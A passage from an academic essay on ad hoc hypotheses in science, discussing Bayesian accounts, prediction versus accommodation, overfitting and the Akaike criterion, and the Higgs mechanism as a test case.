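The second of these is easy to overlook. If E has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5 when T is false, and the rest of the first column of the invented example stays the same, the repair is as improbable as before, but the probability of T ends at 0.81, slightly higher than it began. E is now improbable whether or not T is true, but slightly less so if T is true. Pointing out that A' is unlikely is therefore not enough to show that the anomaly counts against T. A critic also has to show that E is more probable if T is false than if T is true.

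Some accounts call an auxiliary ad hoc only if it, or the theory, ends up with a probability of 0.5 or less. McGrew drops that condition, and an example shows why. If T starts at 0.99 and the other original numbers stay the same, the anomaly lowers the probability of T to 0.92, and the probability of T and A' together is 0.83. Both are well above 0.5, but the anomaly has still counted against T because its defenders needed something improbable.

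McGrew also separates two faults. *Formal* ad hocness is the one just described, in which the need for A' lowers the probability of T. *Argumentative* ad hocness is a mistake in a person's reasoning, which she calls "not counting the cost". In the invented example, one defender of T might lower her confidence in T to 0.31 and keep working on A' because it might be right, while another says that A' has explained the anomaly and stays at 0.8. A' is formally ad hoc for both, but only the second has reasoned badly. McGrew thinks this distinction explains the appeal of the 0.5 condition. Presumably, someone who keeps asserting a theory that is more likely false than true is an obvious case of not counting the cost.

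The distinction is useful for the contraction hypothesis. Lorentz had doubts about the molecular forces and seems to have taken the hypothesis's improbability into account. FitzGerald, who came to think that the Michelson–Morley experiment proved the contraction, seems closer to the second defender. But he might have answered that the other explanations of the experiment were at least as improbable, which would be a relevant reply on McGrew's account.

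### Sharing the blame

These accounts start from the probability of A' given T. Another group of Bayesians started from the Duhem problem and asked how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between T and A. In a 1979 paper, Jon Dorling estimated the probabilities from what scientists believed at the time. His example was the Moon's gradual acceleration, which the astronomer John Couch Adams found in the 1850s that Newton's theory only partly explained. T was Newton's theory, with a prior of 0.9, and A was the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, with a prior of 0.6. Because no rival theory made the observed motion at all likely, T stayed at about 0.9 while A fell to about 0.003. Astronomers did keep Newton's theory and attribute the discrepancy to tidal friction.

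Strevens thinks this leaves the philosophical question open. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), he criticises the approach for begging the question against anyone who denies that the Duhem problem has a solution. Bayes' theorem always produces posteriors for T and A, but their values depend on the probabilities put in. Someone who knows how a dispute ended can choose probabilities that assign the blame correctly.

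To get a general result, Strevens assumes that E bears on T only by refuting the combination of T and A. Learning E then has the same effect on T as learning that T and A are not both true. That combination had a probability of P(A | T)P(T). With it gone, the remaining possibilities add up to 1 − P(A | T)P(T), and T's share of them is P(T)(1 − P(A | T)). So

P(T | E) = P(T)(1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(A | T)P(T)).

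T always loses some probability, unless we were certain of it. It loses less if it was more probable at the start, and less if A was less probable. If T starts at 0.95 and A has a probability of 0.6 given T, T falls only to 0.88. If T starts at 0.2 and A has a probability of 0.95 given T, T falls to about 0.01. The same holds for A, because the derivation doesn't depend on which claim we call the theory, so whichever of the two was less probable loses more.

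Strevens uses this to separate what he calls glorious and desperate rescues. In a glorious rescue, T was much more probable than A, so it is right to change A. In 1846, Newton's theory was close to certain, and astronomers thought another planet was a real possibility. Most of the probability that A loses goes to the few replacements that predict E, which is how Neptune's existence rose from an outside possibility to near certainty before anyone had seen the planet. John Herschel called its existence certain to a degree "hardly inferior to that of ocular demonstration".

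Velikovsky's claim that whole cultures had amnesia, an example Strevens takes from Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, is a desperate rescue. Hardly anybody believed that a comet had caused the miracles of the Bible, and nearly everybody believed that people would have remembered worldwide disasters. The lack of such memories therefore counts more against the comet hypothesis than against the assumption about memory. Strevens adds that Velikovsky may not have been irrational, since he may have thought the comet hypothesis probable and the assumption about memory improbable.

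By this standard Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was as glorious as his proposal of Neptune, since the discovery of Neptune in 1846 could only have made astronomers more confident in Newton's theory. If the two proposals differed, it must have been in how probable a planet inside Mercury's orbit was, given that nobody had noticed one, and the formula does not include that probability.

Strevens and Wilcox also seem to disagree about what made the Neptune hypothesis good. Wilcox thinks that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc depends largely on how probable it is. Strevens points out that the Neptune hypothesis would have had a very low probability before Adams and Le Verrier did their calculations, because it needed a planet in one particular orbit. But the exact path of Uranus was also improbable in advance, whatever the true law of gravity. Suppose there are a thousand possible orbits, each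 of which would produce its own path for Uranus. That divides P(A' | T) by a thousand. If not-T also spreads its probability evenly over the thousand paths, P(E | not-T) shrinks by the same factor, and Wilcox's comparison comes out as before. T does better still if not-T also allows many paths that no planet could cause. So being very specific doesn't in itself count against a repair, as long as we describe the evidence just as specifically.

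### The objection from Fitelson and Waterman

In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The anomaly E rules out T and A together, so either T is true and A is false, or T is false. P(T | E) equals P(T | not both T and A) only if E is equally probable in both cases.

The invented example shows what happens when this fails. Strevens's formula gives T a posterior of 0.29 in both columns, because A' does not appear in it. In the first column, E has a probability of 0.55 if T is true and A false, close to its probability of 0.5 if T is false, and the correct posterior is 0.31. In the second column, E has a probability of only 0.11 if T is true and A false, and the correct posterior is 0.08. The formula is accurate when the defenders have a plausible replacement for A, but it gives T far too high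 a posterior when they do not. This seriously limits the formula as a test for ad hocness, because critics use the term mostly when the replacement looks implausible.

Strevens defends the assumption only for cases such as Neptune, in which the path of Uranus bore on Newton's theory only by showing that the theory gave the wrong prediction when combined with seven planets. He admits that judging this already requires some idea of how evidence reaches the separate parts of a theory, which the formula was supposed to explain, and he replies "Touché" to that criticism. He refers readers to his longer treatment for a more careful statement of the assumption. Gershman, who uses the formula to explain why people hold on to beliefs, notes that he must also assume that only auxiliaries that fit the data well have non-negligible probability. When that is true, a theory with a mistaken auxiliary predicts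 E almost perfectly, and the formula errs only if the rival does not also predict E almost perfectly.

The formula is therefore best taken as measuring only the part of the effect due to the refutation of T and A together. Finding the whole effect requires going back to Bayes' theorem and including how well T does without A, which brings back Wilcox's and McGrew's question about A'.

### Is the charge redundant?

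In *Scientific Reasoning*, Howson and Urbach go further. They think that Popper's and Lakatos's rules for replacing a failed auxiliary are wrong and unnecessary. In their view, the hypothesis that whole cultures suffered amnesia is bad because it is incredible, and calling it ad hoc adds nothing once we have taken its prior probability and likelihood into account.

Howson and Urbach argue partly by counterexample. They call the idea of ad hocness "badly flawed" and cite Neptune. Alan Forrester quotes the passage at length in *Howson and Urbach vs Popper*, a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, and replies, rightly, that the Neptune hypothesis passes Popper's own test. The example does refute Carl Hempel's definition, which Howson and Urbach quote, that a hypothesis is ad hoc if someone introduced it solely to save another from adverse evidence.

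Two of their other examples do apply to Popper and Lakatos. In the first, someone believes that an urn contains only white counters. Thousands of times, he draws a counter, notes its colour and puts it back, and about half the draws are red. He concludes that the urn holds red and white counters in roughly equal numbers. His only evidence for this is the evidence that refuted his first belief. Even if the urn is destroyed straight after the last draw, so that he can never get more evidence, his conclusion is plainly reasonable.

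A defender of Popper can say that the man has given up the claim he was testing, so he has rescued nothing. That answer does not work for the second example. Geneticists suppose that a plant inherits two traits by Mendel's laws, through genes on different chromosomes. Breeding then produces far more plants with both traits than expected. The geneticists keep Mendel's laws and conclude that the genes lie on the same chromosome. Here T is Mendel's theory, A the assumption of separate chromosomes and A' the assumption of a shared one. Howson and Urbach think the breeding results that refuted A are enough to establish A' without independent support.

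The genetic example is a strong objection to the view that a hypothesis needs independent support. It is a weaker objection to requiring independent testability, because geneticists could test A' further by breeding more plants and mapping the genes. On a Bayesian account, the results were enough because geneticists already knew that a chromosome carries many genes, which made A' fairly probable, and no other hypothesis predicted the surplus nearly so well.

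Gershman comes close to dropping the concept of ad hocness. He says that his analysis cannot determine whether a hypothesis is ad hoc, and he treats the term as just a label for hypotheses with a low prior and a high likelihood. Other Bayesians want to keep the concept. Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence*, wants to use probability to define ad hocness and to justify disliking it, and Wilcox and McGrew have the same aim. Horwich's example is the theory that metals release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. Because the ashes weigh more than the metal did, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

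Both sides agree about which probabilities matter. They disagree about whether "ad hoc" is a useful name for a certain pattern among them, but little seems to depend on that. More interestingly, the redundancy claim implies that Popper, Lakatos, Leplin and Schindler were all looking for something that can be inferred from the probabilities. Whether that is true depends on where the probabilities come from.

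### Where the priors come from

Bayes' theorem specifies how to revise probabilities but not which ones to start with. According to Strevens, Howson and Urbach accept a fairly radical form of personalism, the view that people may start with nearly any probabilities that are consistent with one another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that prior probabilities can be used to detect bad repairs. If Velikovsky gave his comet a probability of 0.99 and the reliability of collective memory 0.3, then by his own figures the amnesia was a glorious rescue, and a personalist can't say he was mistaken. He and his critics would differ about priors in the way Hunt thought people differ about taste.

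Strevens describes two ways to be less permissive. One is to ask people to be fair-minded, which means not giving any serious hypothesis a prior so low that evidence would take very long to raise it. People who start far apart will then converge as evidence accumulates. This works well for a repair that makes new predictions, as in the invented example, where one successful test raised the probability of T from 0.08 to 0.44. It doesn't work for a repair that makes none, since two people who disagree about whether God planted the fossils will go on disagreeing however many they dig up. Independent testability therefore matters in a Bayesian account, because without it evidence can't correct a bad prior.

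The other way is to set a new hypothesis's prior according to how well similar hypotheses have done. If simple laws have usually done better than complicated ones, one can give a new simple law a higher probability before testing it. Strevens reports that most Bayesians dislike this because it adds a second method of learning from experience alongside Bayes' theorem. But scientists seem to argue this way about ad hoc hypotheses. For instance, the physicists who objected to a fundamental Higgs field were generalising from other broken symmetries.

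If that is how people arrive at a low prior for A', the other criteria serve as reasons for it. We give the contraction of moving bodies a low probability because no accepted theory led anyone to expect it, which is Schindler's criterion. We give a planet beyond Uranus a higher one because astronomers had already found a planet beyond Saturn. The redundancy claim then holds only in the sense that someone who knows the final probability no longer needs the criteria, though she needed them, or something like them, to work it out.

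### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

A harder problem for the Bayesian accounts is that they use the probability of A' before E, but people usually invent A' because of E and so never had a probability for it. For example, no physicist in 1886 had an opinion on whether moving bodies shorten by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²).

In the ideal calculation, it doesn't matter whether anyone has proposed A'. The invented example gave T a posterior of 0.31 either way, because the calculation included every auxiliary from the beginning. If a reasoner had already thought of every auxiliary, learning of the anomaly would raise her probability for A', and proposing A' would change nothing further. Proposing A' can change real people's opinions only because they had overlooked it.

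So the Bayesian has to reconstruct the missing probability. Strevens reports that Howson and Urbach suggest reasoning as though one did not yet know E. Strevens finds this hard to do, because E may have been known since before the scientists were born, and then nobody can say what they would have expected without it. Wilcox's remark about the creationist who had never heard of fossils is an attempt at such a reconstruction, and it is convincing because the answer is clear. The answer would be much less clear for Lorentz, whose argument from molecular forces came after the contraction hypothesis.

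The rival to T is also a problem, because if T is false, the truth may be a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Strevens calls this possibility the reserve hypothesis. The calculation requires a prior probability for it and a figure for how probable E would be if it were true. One can assume that unknown theories predict E about as well as the known ones do, but then, as Strevens remarks, there would be little point in looking for them.

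Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, discuss when one can leave theories that nobody has written down out of the calculation. It is safer when at least one known theory gives the evidence a reasonably large probability, but they point out that scientists have often observed very surprising things when no known theory did. For example, before Einstein, no accepted theory predicted Mercury's motion, so its effect on Newton's theory depended on how likely the motion was on a theory that nobody had written down. In the invented example, changing that likelihood from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the probability of T from 0.31 to 0.81, making T probably true instead of probably false.

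On McGrew's account, A' is ad hoc only if not-T has no similar handicap. To show this, a critic needs a definite rival theory. If the critic says only that T is probably false somewhere, the defender may fairly ask how the alternative explains the anomaly.

### Popper's preference for the improbable

Popper would have rejected the whole approach because he wanted scientists to look for improbable theories. Bayesians who judge repairs by their probability seem to recommend the opposite.

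After the anomaly in the first column of the table, the probability that T is true with *some* auxiliary other than A is 0.31, and the probability that T is true with A' in particular is 0.28. The vaguer repair is always at least as probable as the specific one, because it is true whenever the specific one is. In 1846 "something we haven't noticed is disturbing Uranus" was more probable than "there is a planet at this spot". If scientists had wanted only to believe what was most probable, they would have stopped at the first claim, and Galle would not have known where to look.

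A Bayesian can still explain why the specific repair was the better one to propose. The new test's success could raise the probability of T to 0.97 because T and A' together gave that success a probability of 0.9. The vague repair would have provided no test to run. Less specific repairs lose less when a prediction fails, but they also gain less when one succeeds. Popper's preference makes sense as advice about which repairs to develop, while the Bayesian accounts are about how far to believe them in the meantime.

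The two pieces of advice can conflict over the same hypothesis. An A' with a probability of 0.001 may be worth testing if the test is cheap and decisive, although by Wilcox's standard it is 500 times too improbable to save the theory. It would then be correct to call A' ad hoc on the evidence, but misleading to treat that as a reason not to test it. McGrew's distinction allows for this, because a scientist who tests such a hypothesis while admitting how little she believes it has taken its improbability into account.

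## Does it matter why the hypothesis was proposed?

The Bayesian calculations don't depend on why anyone proposed a hypothesis. A' has the same probability given T whether its author was trying to save T or had never heard of the anomaly. This may seem to leave something out, since "ad hoc" suggests a purpose. Zahar's definition of ad hoc₁ does depend on purpose. He calls a theory ad hoc₁ if it has no novel consequences, and he counts a fact as novel only if the theory's author was not trying to explain it.

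Votsis tests this definition on an imaginary case. An old hypothesis explains only one fact, O1. Two scientists, F and G, independently construct the same new hypothesis, which explains only O1 and O2. G was trying to explain O2, but F was not. Perhaps F wanted a simpler explanation of O1 and noticed later that O2 also followed. Under the definition, O2 is a novel consequence for F, so the hypothesis isn't ad hoc for her, but it has no novel consequences for G, so it is ad hoc for G.

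Both verdicts can stand if "ad hoc" describes a hypothesis together with its history, as "second-hand" does a car, but then the term no longer gives anyone a reason to doubt the hypothesis. F and G have the same hypothesis and the same two facts in its favour, and a third scientist who reads both their papers can't believe it more because of F and less because of G. Zahar could reply that ad hocness is subjective, but Votsis points out that Zahar was not a subjectivist.

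*Objectivity in confirmation* (Votsis 2013) considers making the verdicts agree by counting a fact as novel only if no scientist anywhere who constructed the hypothesis was trying to explain that fact. Nobody could apply this rule, because nobody knows what every scientist in the universe was trying to do. Zahar's definition therefore fails as a guide to belief, at least as he stated it.

### Unknown, untargeted or unused

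Philosophers discuss the same problem as a contrast between prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to fit that fact. *Predictivism* is the view that facts support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them. Its supporters disagree about which facts count as predictions, or as novel:

- Temporal novelty: nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory.
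- Novelty by aim: the theorist was not trying to explain the fact. This is Zahar's definition.
- Use-novelty: the theorist did not use the fact to construct the theory, even if she knew about it.

One good reason to care about temporal novelty is that nobody can adjust a theory to fit a fact that nobody knows. But requiring temporal novelty makes the strength of the evidence depend on dates. An astronomer's measurement would support a theory less if he published it a week before the theorist finished her work than if he published it a week after, even if she had never seen it.

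Aiming to explain a fact is also different from using it to build a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that Zahar defined novelty by the theorist's aim but illustrated it with a case of use. Worrall adds that an anomaly may prompt someone to look for a new theory without any details of the anomaly going into the theory she finds. Conversely, a physicist can use a measurement to build a theory without wanting to explain that measurement.

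Worrall is interested in the use of a fact to fix a free parameter, meaning a number that the core theory leaves open. His example is the wavelength of the yellow light from sodium.

1. The wave theory says that light is a wave, but not what wavelength sodium light has.
2. If the light passes through two narrow slits a distance s apart, it forms bright bands on a screen at distance D. The theory implies that the bands are λD/s apart, where λ is the wavelength.
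3. With slits half a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, a physicist finds bands 1.18 millimetres apart. So λ is about 590 millionths of a millimetre.
4. She now sends the light through a single slit of width w. The theory implies that the first dark band lies λD/w from the centre. For a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, that is 5.9 millimetres.

Any spacing in step 3 would have given some wavelength, so the measured spacing could not count against the wave theory. Worrall says that the measurement supports the value of λ only if we already accept the theory, and that it gives the theory no support. The prediction in step 4 could fail, so if it succeeds, it supports both the value and the theory.

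Worrall treats the Neptune hypothesis the same way. The number, masses and orbits of the planets were the free parameters, and Adams and Le Verrier used the path of Uranus to fix them. That path therefore supported the Neptune hypothesis only conditionally, and Galle's observation provided the real support for Newton's theory.

Worrall seems a little too strict about Uranus when he puts the Neptune and Vulcan proposals exactly on a par until astronomers looked for the planets. Astronomers had followed Uranus for more than sixty years, and one extra planet can't produce just any path, so finding a mass and an orbit that fitted the whole record was partly a test. Mercury's extra precession was a single steady rate, which planets of many different masses at different distances could produce. By Worrall's own way of counting, the Neptune hypothesis had already passed a test that the Vulcan hypothesis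 had not, and people could have noticed this difference before the search.

Votsis argues that use-novelty doesn't avoid the problem of the two scientists. Adapting an objection by Alan Musgrave, he imagines a theory with one free parameter and two facts, either of which would fix the parameter's value. Scientist A uses the first fact to fix it and predicts the second, and scientist B does the reverse. By Worrall's rule, only the second fact gives the theory real support for A, and only the first does for B. Worrall replies that this doesn't matter, because both scientists agree that the theory has one fact's worth of real support. Votsis objects that they still disagree about which fact provides it, although Worrall wants the same evidence to support the same theory equally for everyone.

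Worrall's reply seems better than Votsis allows. Two points are always enough to fix a straight line, so if three points lie on one line, we have one point's worth of evidence that the relation is straight. It makes no sense to ask which point supplies it. But if support comes from the facts as a group, it no longer matters which fact anyone used or how the hypothesis came about, only how many free parameters it has.

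### Mercury and general relativity

The usual test case is Mercury's precession, which Einstein's general theory of relativity explained in 1915. It was not temporally novel, since Le Verrier had reported it more than half a century earlier. Yet nearly everyone thinks it was strong evidence for the theory, which is a serious problem for anyone who requires evidence to be temporally novel.

Zahar thought that Einstein had not used Mercury's behaviour to construct the theory. But the historians and philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour found letters from Einstein to Arnold Sommerfeld and Lorentz that suggest otherwise. According to Votsis, Einstein says in them that he chose between versions of the theory partly by whether they accounted correctly for the precession. If so, the precession was not novel by aim, and Einstein used it at least to choose a version.

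Whether it fixed a free parameter is a separate question, which the letters don't decide. General relativity implies that an orbit turns by an extra angle of

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

on each circuit, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit) and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is about a tenth of a second of arc per circuit, or 43 seconds per century, as astronomers observe. Every quantity in the formula was known from other measurements, so there was nothing to adjust.

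Musgrave proposed a further test, which compares a theory with its rivals. On this view, the precession was novel for general relativity because the best existing rival, Newton's theory, did not straightforwardly imply it. The letters don't affect this result either.

These verdicts support accounts that ignore what Einstein intended. It would be odd to lose confidence in general relativity after reading his letters. But his intentions may matter a little. Suppose he had tried a hundred sets of equations and kept the only one that gave 43 seconds. The agreement would be much less impressive, even though the final equations contain no adjustable number, because choosing among a hundred theories is not very different from choosing among a hundred values of a parameter.

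### History as evidence

Most predictivists now defend the modest view that knowing how someone arrived at a theory can help us find faults that are hard to see in the theory itself. They don't think that prediction has any power of its own.

In Peter Lipton's version, a scientist who already knows the result she has to explain has a motive to fudge, forcing her theory to fit the result and perhaps making the theory worse. A scientist who doesn't know the result has no such motive. Critics ask why others can't examine the theory and see whether its author has fudged it. Lipton answered that scientists are imperfect judges of this, especially in their own work, so they should look harder at a theory that was built to fit the data. This is a reason for caution about G's hypothesis, but the caution should disappear if F, who had no motive to fudge, arrives at exactly the same one.

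The hypothesis itself may also not show how much searching led to it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. Suppose that none of the features had any effect, that the researchers made 100 independent comparisons, and that each had a 5 per cent chance of producing a striking correlation by accident. They should expect about five such correlations, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99 per cent. A paper that reported only one of them would look just like a paper by someone who had predicted it and made one comparison, so readers need to know how the researchers found it.

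Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that concerns about motives can also make accommodated evidence more trustworthy than predicted evidence. Data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theorist accommodated them, presumably because someone who has already committed to a prediction has more to gain from data that agree with it.

### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

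Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain more exactly what can go wrong with accommodation. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory rarely fits them perfectly. A theory that fits them too closely is overfitted. It matches the errors as well as the real pattern, so it will predict badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists don't guard against overfitting.

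Their account draws on earlier work by Malcolm Forster and Sober, who used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to say when a simpler or less ad hoc theory will predict better. A model here is a family of curves with k adjustable numbers. To score it, one finds the curve in the family that makes the data most probable, takes the natural logarithm of that probability and subtracts k:

score = log P(data | best curve) − k.

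The score estimates how accurately the model will predict new data of the same kind, so a higher score is better.

For example, suppose that y is always twice x, and that someone measures y when x is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Her measurements are alternately one unit too high and one unit too low, so she gets 1, 1, 5, 5, 9 and 9. She considers two models.

- A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. The best line is y = 0.43 + 1.83x. It misses every point, and the squares of the misses add up to 5.5.
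- A polynomial with powers of x up to the fifth has six adjustable numbers. With six points to fit, it can pass through all of them exactly.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the probability is a constant minus half the sum of the squared errors. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for both models, the line scores −2.7 − 2 = −4.7 and the polynomial scores 0 − 6 = −6. The line scores higher, although it fits the data worse. When x is 6, the true value of y is 12, and the line predicts 11.4 while the polynomial predicts −51.

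The polynomial resembles a theory that its defenders have patched once for every awkward result. The score gives some indication of when a revision is unreasonable, which is what Forster and Sober mean by "ad hoc". A repair that adds one adjustable number raises the score only if it multiplies the probability of the data by more than about 2.7. This gives a reason to distrust ad hoc repairs whatever the defenders' motives, because repairs that improve the fit too little for the flexibility they add tend to predict worse.

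However, the rule permits special corrections for large anomalies, because it detects needless flexibility but not the lack of an explanation. If the last measurement had been 30 instead of 9, a special correction for x = 5 would easily have improved the score despite the added complexity. Exempting the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit would also improve the score, because the poisoning was a glaring failure and the exemption adds little complexity.

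Counting adjustable numbers doesn't always work either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new data well, which most statisticians would not have expected. Whether this is a puzzle depends on the definition of overfitting. These models have not overfitted if the term means fitting in a way that leads to bad predictions. But if it means using a more complex model than one should, then complexity is a less reliable sign of bad predictions than one would expect from the Akaike score.

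Hitchcock and Sober use overfitting to explain when history matters. Penny sees part of the data, proposes a theory and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she proposes hers. If we can compare the two theories' scores, or if the theories are the same, it makes no difference who predicted what. But if we know only that Penny's predictions succeeded and that Annie's theory fits, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the data she saw, since someone who had fitted the polynomial to the six points would have been badly wrong about the seventh. Annie's theory could fit closely either because it is good or because it is overfitted.

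### Content and evidence alone

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis stronger. A lucky guess is no better supported for having been made before the data were seen. Leplin similarly could not see how a theorist's hopes and intentions could affect whether her theory is well supported.

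Colin Howson used prior probabilities to explain why prediction seems to have an advantage over accommodation. Suppose that two general theories each have a prior probability of 0.2. One implies the result E. The other has a free parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives E, so the version with that value has a prior probability of 0.02. When E occurs, it eliminates the other nine versions, and the theory that predicted E is ten times as probable as the one that accommodated it. The calculation agrees with Worrall's verdict about free parameters and doesn't depend on what either theorist wanted or knew.

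Howson also rejected the argument that, because a fact had no chance of refuting a theory built to fit it, the fact can't support that theory. However someone thought of the theory, its consequences are the same and the experiment could have produced a different result. In Mayo's example, someone adds up the examination scores of everyone in a class, divides by the number of students and announces that the average is 1121. She built this hypothesis entirely from the scores, but they establish it conclusively. Worrall denied that this was a genuine case of confirmation, partly because the scores could not have refuted whatever average she arrived at. Votsis replies that if she had guessed 1121 beforehand, she would have checked it by doing the same calculation with the same scores, and nobody would deny that they supported her guess.

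Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Patrick Maher's analysis of the coin tosses does not show that the order matters in any scientifically significant way. His disagreement with Howson is therefore smaller than it looks, since both their accounts depend on the theory and the evidence.

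The two-scientists case supports Bamford's complaint that Popper's followers confuse a person's intentions with the logic of her hypothesis. The best examples on the other side, such as the search through many correlations, don't refute this. The number of comparisons the researchers made is a fact about how they produced the evidence, and a reader can take it into account without asking what they hoped to find. Motives are useful as clues when a reader can't find out how the evidence was produced.

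### Do scientists prefer predictions?

Historians disagree about whether scientists give more weight to successful predictions than to explanations of known facts. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy. The theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, and the spot was there. Worrall argued that the judges paid much more attention to the theory's account of the long-known pattern of light near a straight edge. The historian Stephen Brush argues that scientists did care that Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table had predicted new elements, but Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute this. *State of the field* reports that scholars have repeatedly reassessed the main cases without agreeing.

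In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers. Among other things, he asked what they thought was better evidence for a theory.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
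| Known phenomena explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

The preference for prediction is narrow, and social scientists don't share it. Schindler suggests that social scientists may have less use for predictions because societies are complicated and hard to experiment on, or that they ought to value predictions more. Respondents chose to take part, and another 226 people did not finish the survey, so the figures may not represent scientists in general. The survey also recorded what people say about evidence, which may differ from how they treat it.

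Schindler also asked about ad hoc hypotheses. Only about a quarter of the scientists said that nobody should ever use them, and most said that they were acceptable in some circumstances, such as when there was no alternative. He then told respondents that ad hoc hypotheses are introduced to save a theory from refutation, and asked how else one could recognise them. In every group, the largest share agreed that they lack independent support, and the next largest that they have many free parameters. The fewest agreed with his own proposal, that they don't cohere with what we know, although more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

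Schindler left Worrall's use-novelty off the list, partly because he doubted that respondents would understand what it means to use evidence in constructing a theory. His question already included the aim of saving a theory, so the answers can't show whether scientists would call a hypothesis ad hoc if its author had no such aim.

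## Can later confirmation remove the charge?

Later evidence cannot change a theorist's reasons for proposing a hypothesis, so it cannot remove a charge based on those reasons. If a hypothesis is ad hoc because its only evidence is the anomaly it was meant to explain, new evidence does remove the charge. On Schindler's view, a hypothesis is ad hoc when no accepted theory gives a reason to believe it, so an experiment can show that it is true without making it less ad hoc. The last two views conflict most clearly over the Higgs mechanism, which physicists called ad hoc for decades before they found the particle it implied.

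### The Higgs mechanism

The Higgs mechanism reconciles particle masses with gauge invariance. Equations are gauge invariant if they keep their form when the description of the fields changes independently at every point of space and time. Without this property, the standard model stops giving sensible predictions at high energies, but the obvious way to write particle masses into its equations destroys this property. Sheldon Glashow wrote the masses in anyway in 1961. In 1967 Steven Weinberg left them out and added the Higgs field, which gives particles mass by interacting with them. Gerard 't Hooft proved in 1971 that the resulting theory is mathematically sound.

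Here T is the standard model without the Higgs field, E the fact that electrons and other particles have mass, and A' the Higgs field. The case doesn't quite fit Leplin's first condition, that a hypothesis rescues a theory from an experimental anomaly. Physicists knew that electrons have mass long before anyone wrote down T, and nobody ever offered T, in which every particle is massless, as a description of our world. Friederich and colleagues conclude that the condition is too narrow, since physicists called the mechanism ad hoc regardless. They collected what physicists had said:

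- The mechanism explains how a quark can have a mass, but not why it has the mass it does. Gian Francesco Giudice counted 13 adjustable numbers that experimenters have to supply, and said that this part of the theory looked "frightfully ad hoc".
- Edward Farhi and Roman Jackiw complained in 1982 that theorists had introduced fundamental scalar (spinless) fields "in an ad hoc manner". The scalar particles that physicists already knew, such as pions, consist of smaller ones.
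- Jackiw wrote in 1998 that particle physicists had merely postulated the field that breaks the symmetry, which he called an "ad hoc extension".
- Lee Smolin found an "ad hoc quality" in the mechanism in 1997, and went on to say that nobody had yet observed a Higgs particle.

The complaint about fine-tuning comes from a calculation. The mass that experimenters measure combines a "bare" mass, which is a free parameter, with a contribution from the particle's interactions. For a scalar particle, leaving out numerical factors,

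m² ≈ m₀² + Λ²

where m is the measured mass, m₀² the bare term, which can be negative, and Λ the energy at which the standard model stops being valid. If the model holds up to the Planck scale, where gravity becomes important, Λ is about 10¹⁹ GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The measured mass is 125 GeV, so Λ² is about 10³⁴ times m², and the two terms on the right must cancel almost perfectly to leave so small a remainder. For the other fundamental particles, which have a spin of ½ or 1, the contribution from interactions grows much more slowly with Λ, and the problem doesn't arise.

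On 4 July 2012, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. The properties they had measured matched those of the Higgs particle. For Friederich and colleagues, the Higgs mechanism was then no longer ad hoc, because they regard the lack of independent evidence as the central condition for being ad hoc.

They had already rejected an earlier candidate. Weinberg's model implied a relation between the masses of the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force, and the relative strengths of two kinds of weak interaction. Experimenters confirmed it very precisely. But the relation would also hold if the Higgs field consisted of something smaller, and the complaint was about a *fundamental* scalar field. This is a good reason not to count the relation. It also weakens the case for counting the 2012 discovery of the Higgs particle,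 because a composite Higgs field could produce a particle too. The particle's properties count against some composite versions, but its discovery is much stronger evidence that the particle exists than that it is fundamental.

Schindler's simpler objection is that the discovery answered none of the other complaints. He thinks the mechanism may remain ad hoc until someone finds a better theory that agrees with the facts. The physicist Michael Peskin's remarks support him. In a lecture he wrote up in August 2012, after the announcement, Peskin said physicists should be ashamed to be satisfied with such an account of mass, because they put in the numbers by hand.

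However, Schindler's list leaves out the complaint that nobody had seen the particle, which some physicists raised alongside the others. Farhi and Jackiw objected that there was no experimental evidence for fundamental scalar fields and no other compelling theoretical reason for them. The discovery went a long way towards answering the first objection but did not address the second. These physicists' objections therefore don't support either account over the other. They had at least two grounds for the charge, so asking whether the charge as a whole survived is misleading.

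Friederich and colleagues think the discovery made the other criticisms more pressing. While the Higgs mechanism was still a tentative hypothesis, physicists could hope that it was a rough stand-in for a deeper theory without these defects. Many had called finding the Higgs particle and nothing else the "nightmare scenario". If the mechanism is true as it stands, some of the principles physicists used to judge it, such as the rule against fine-tuning, may be wrong.

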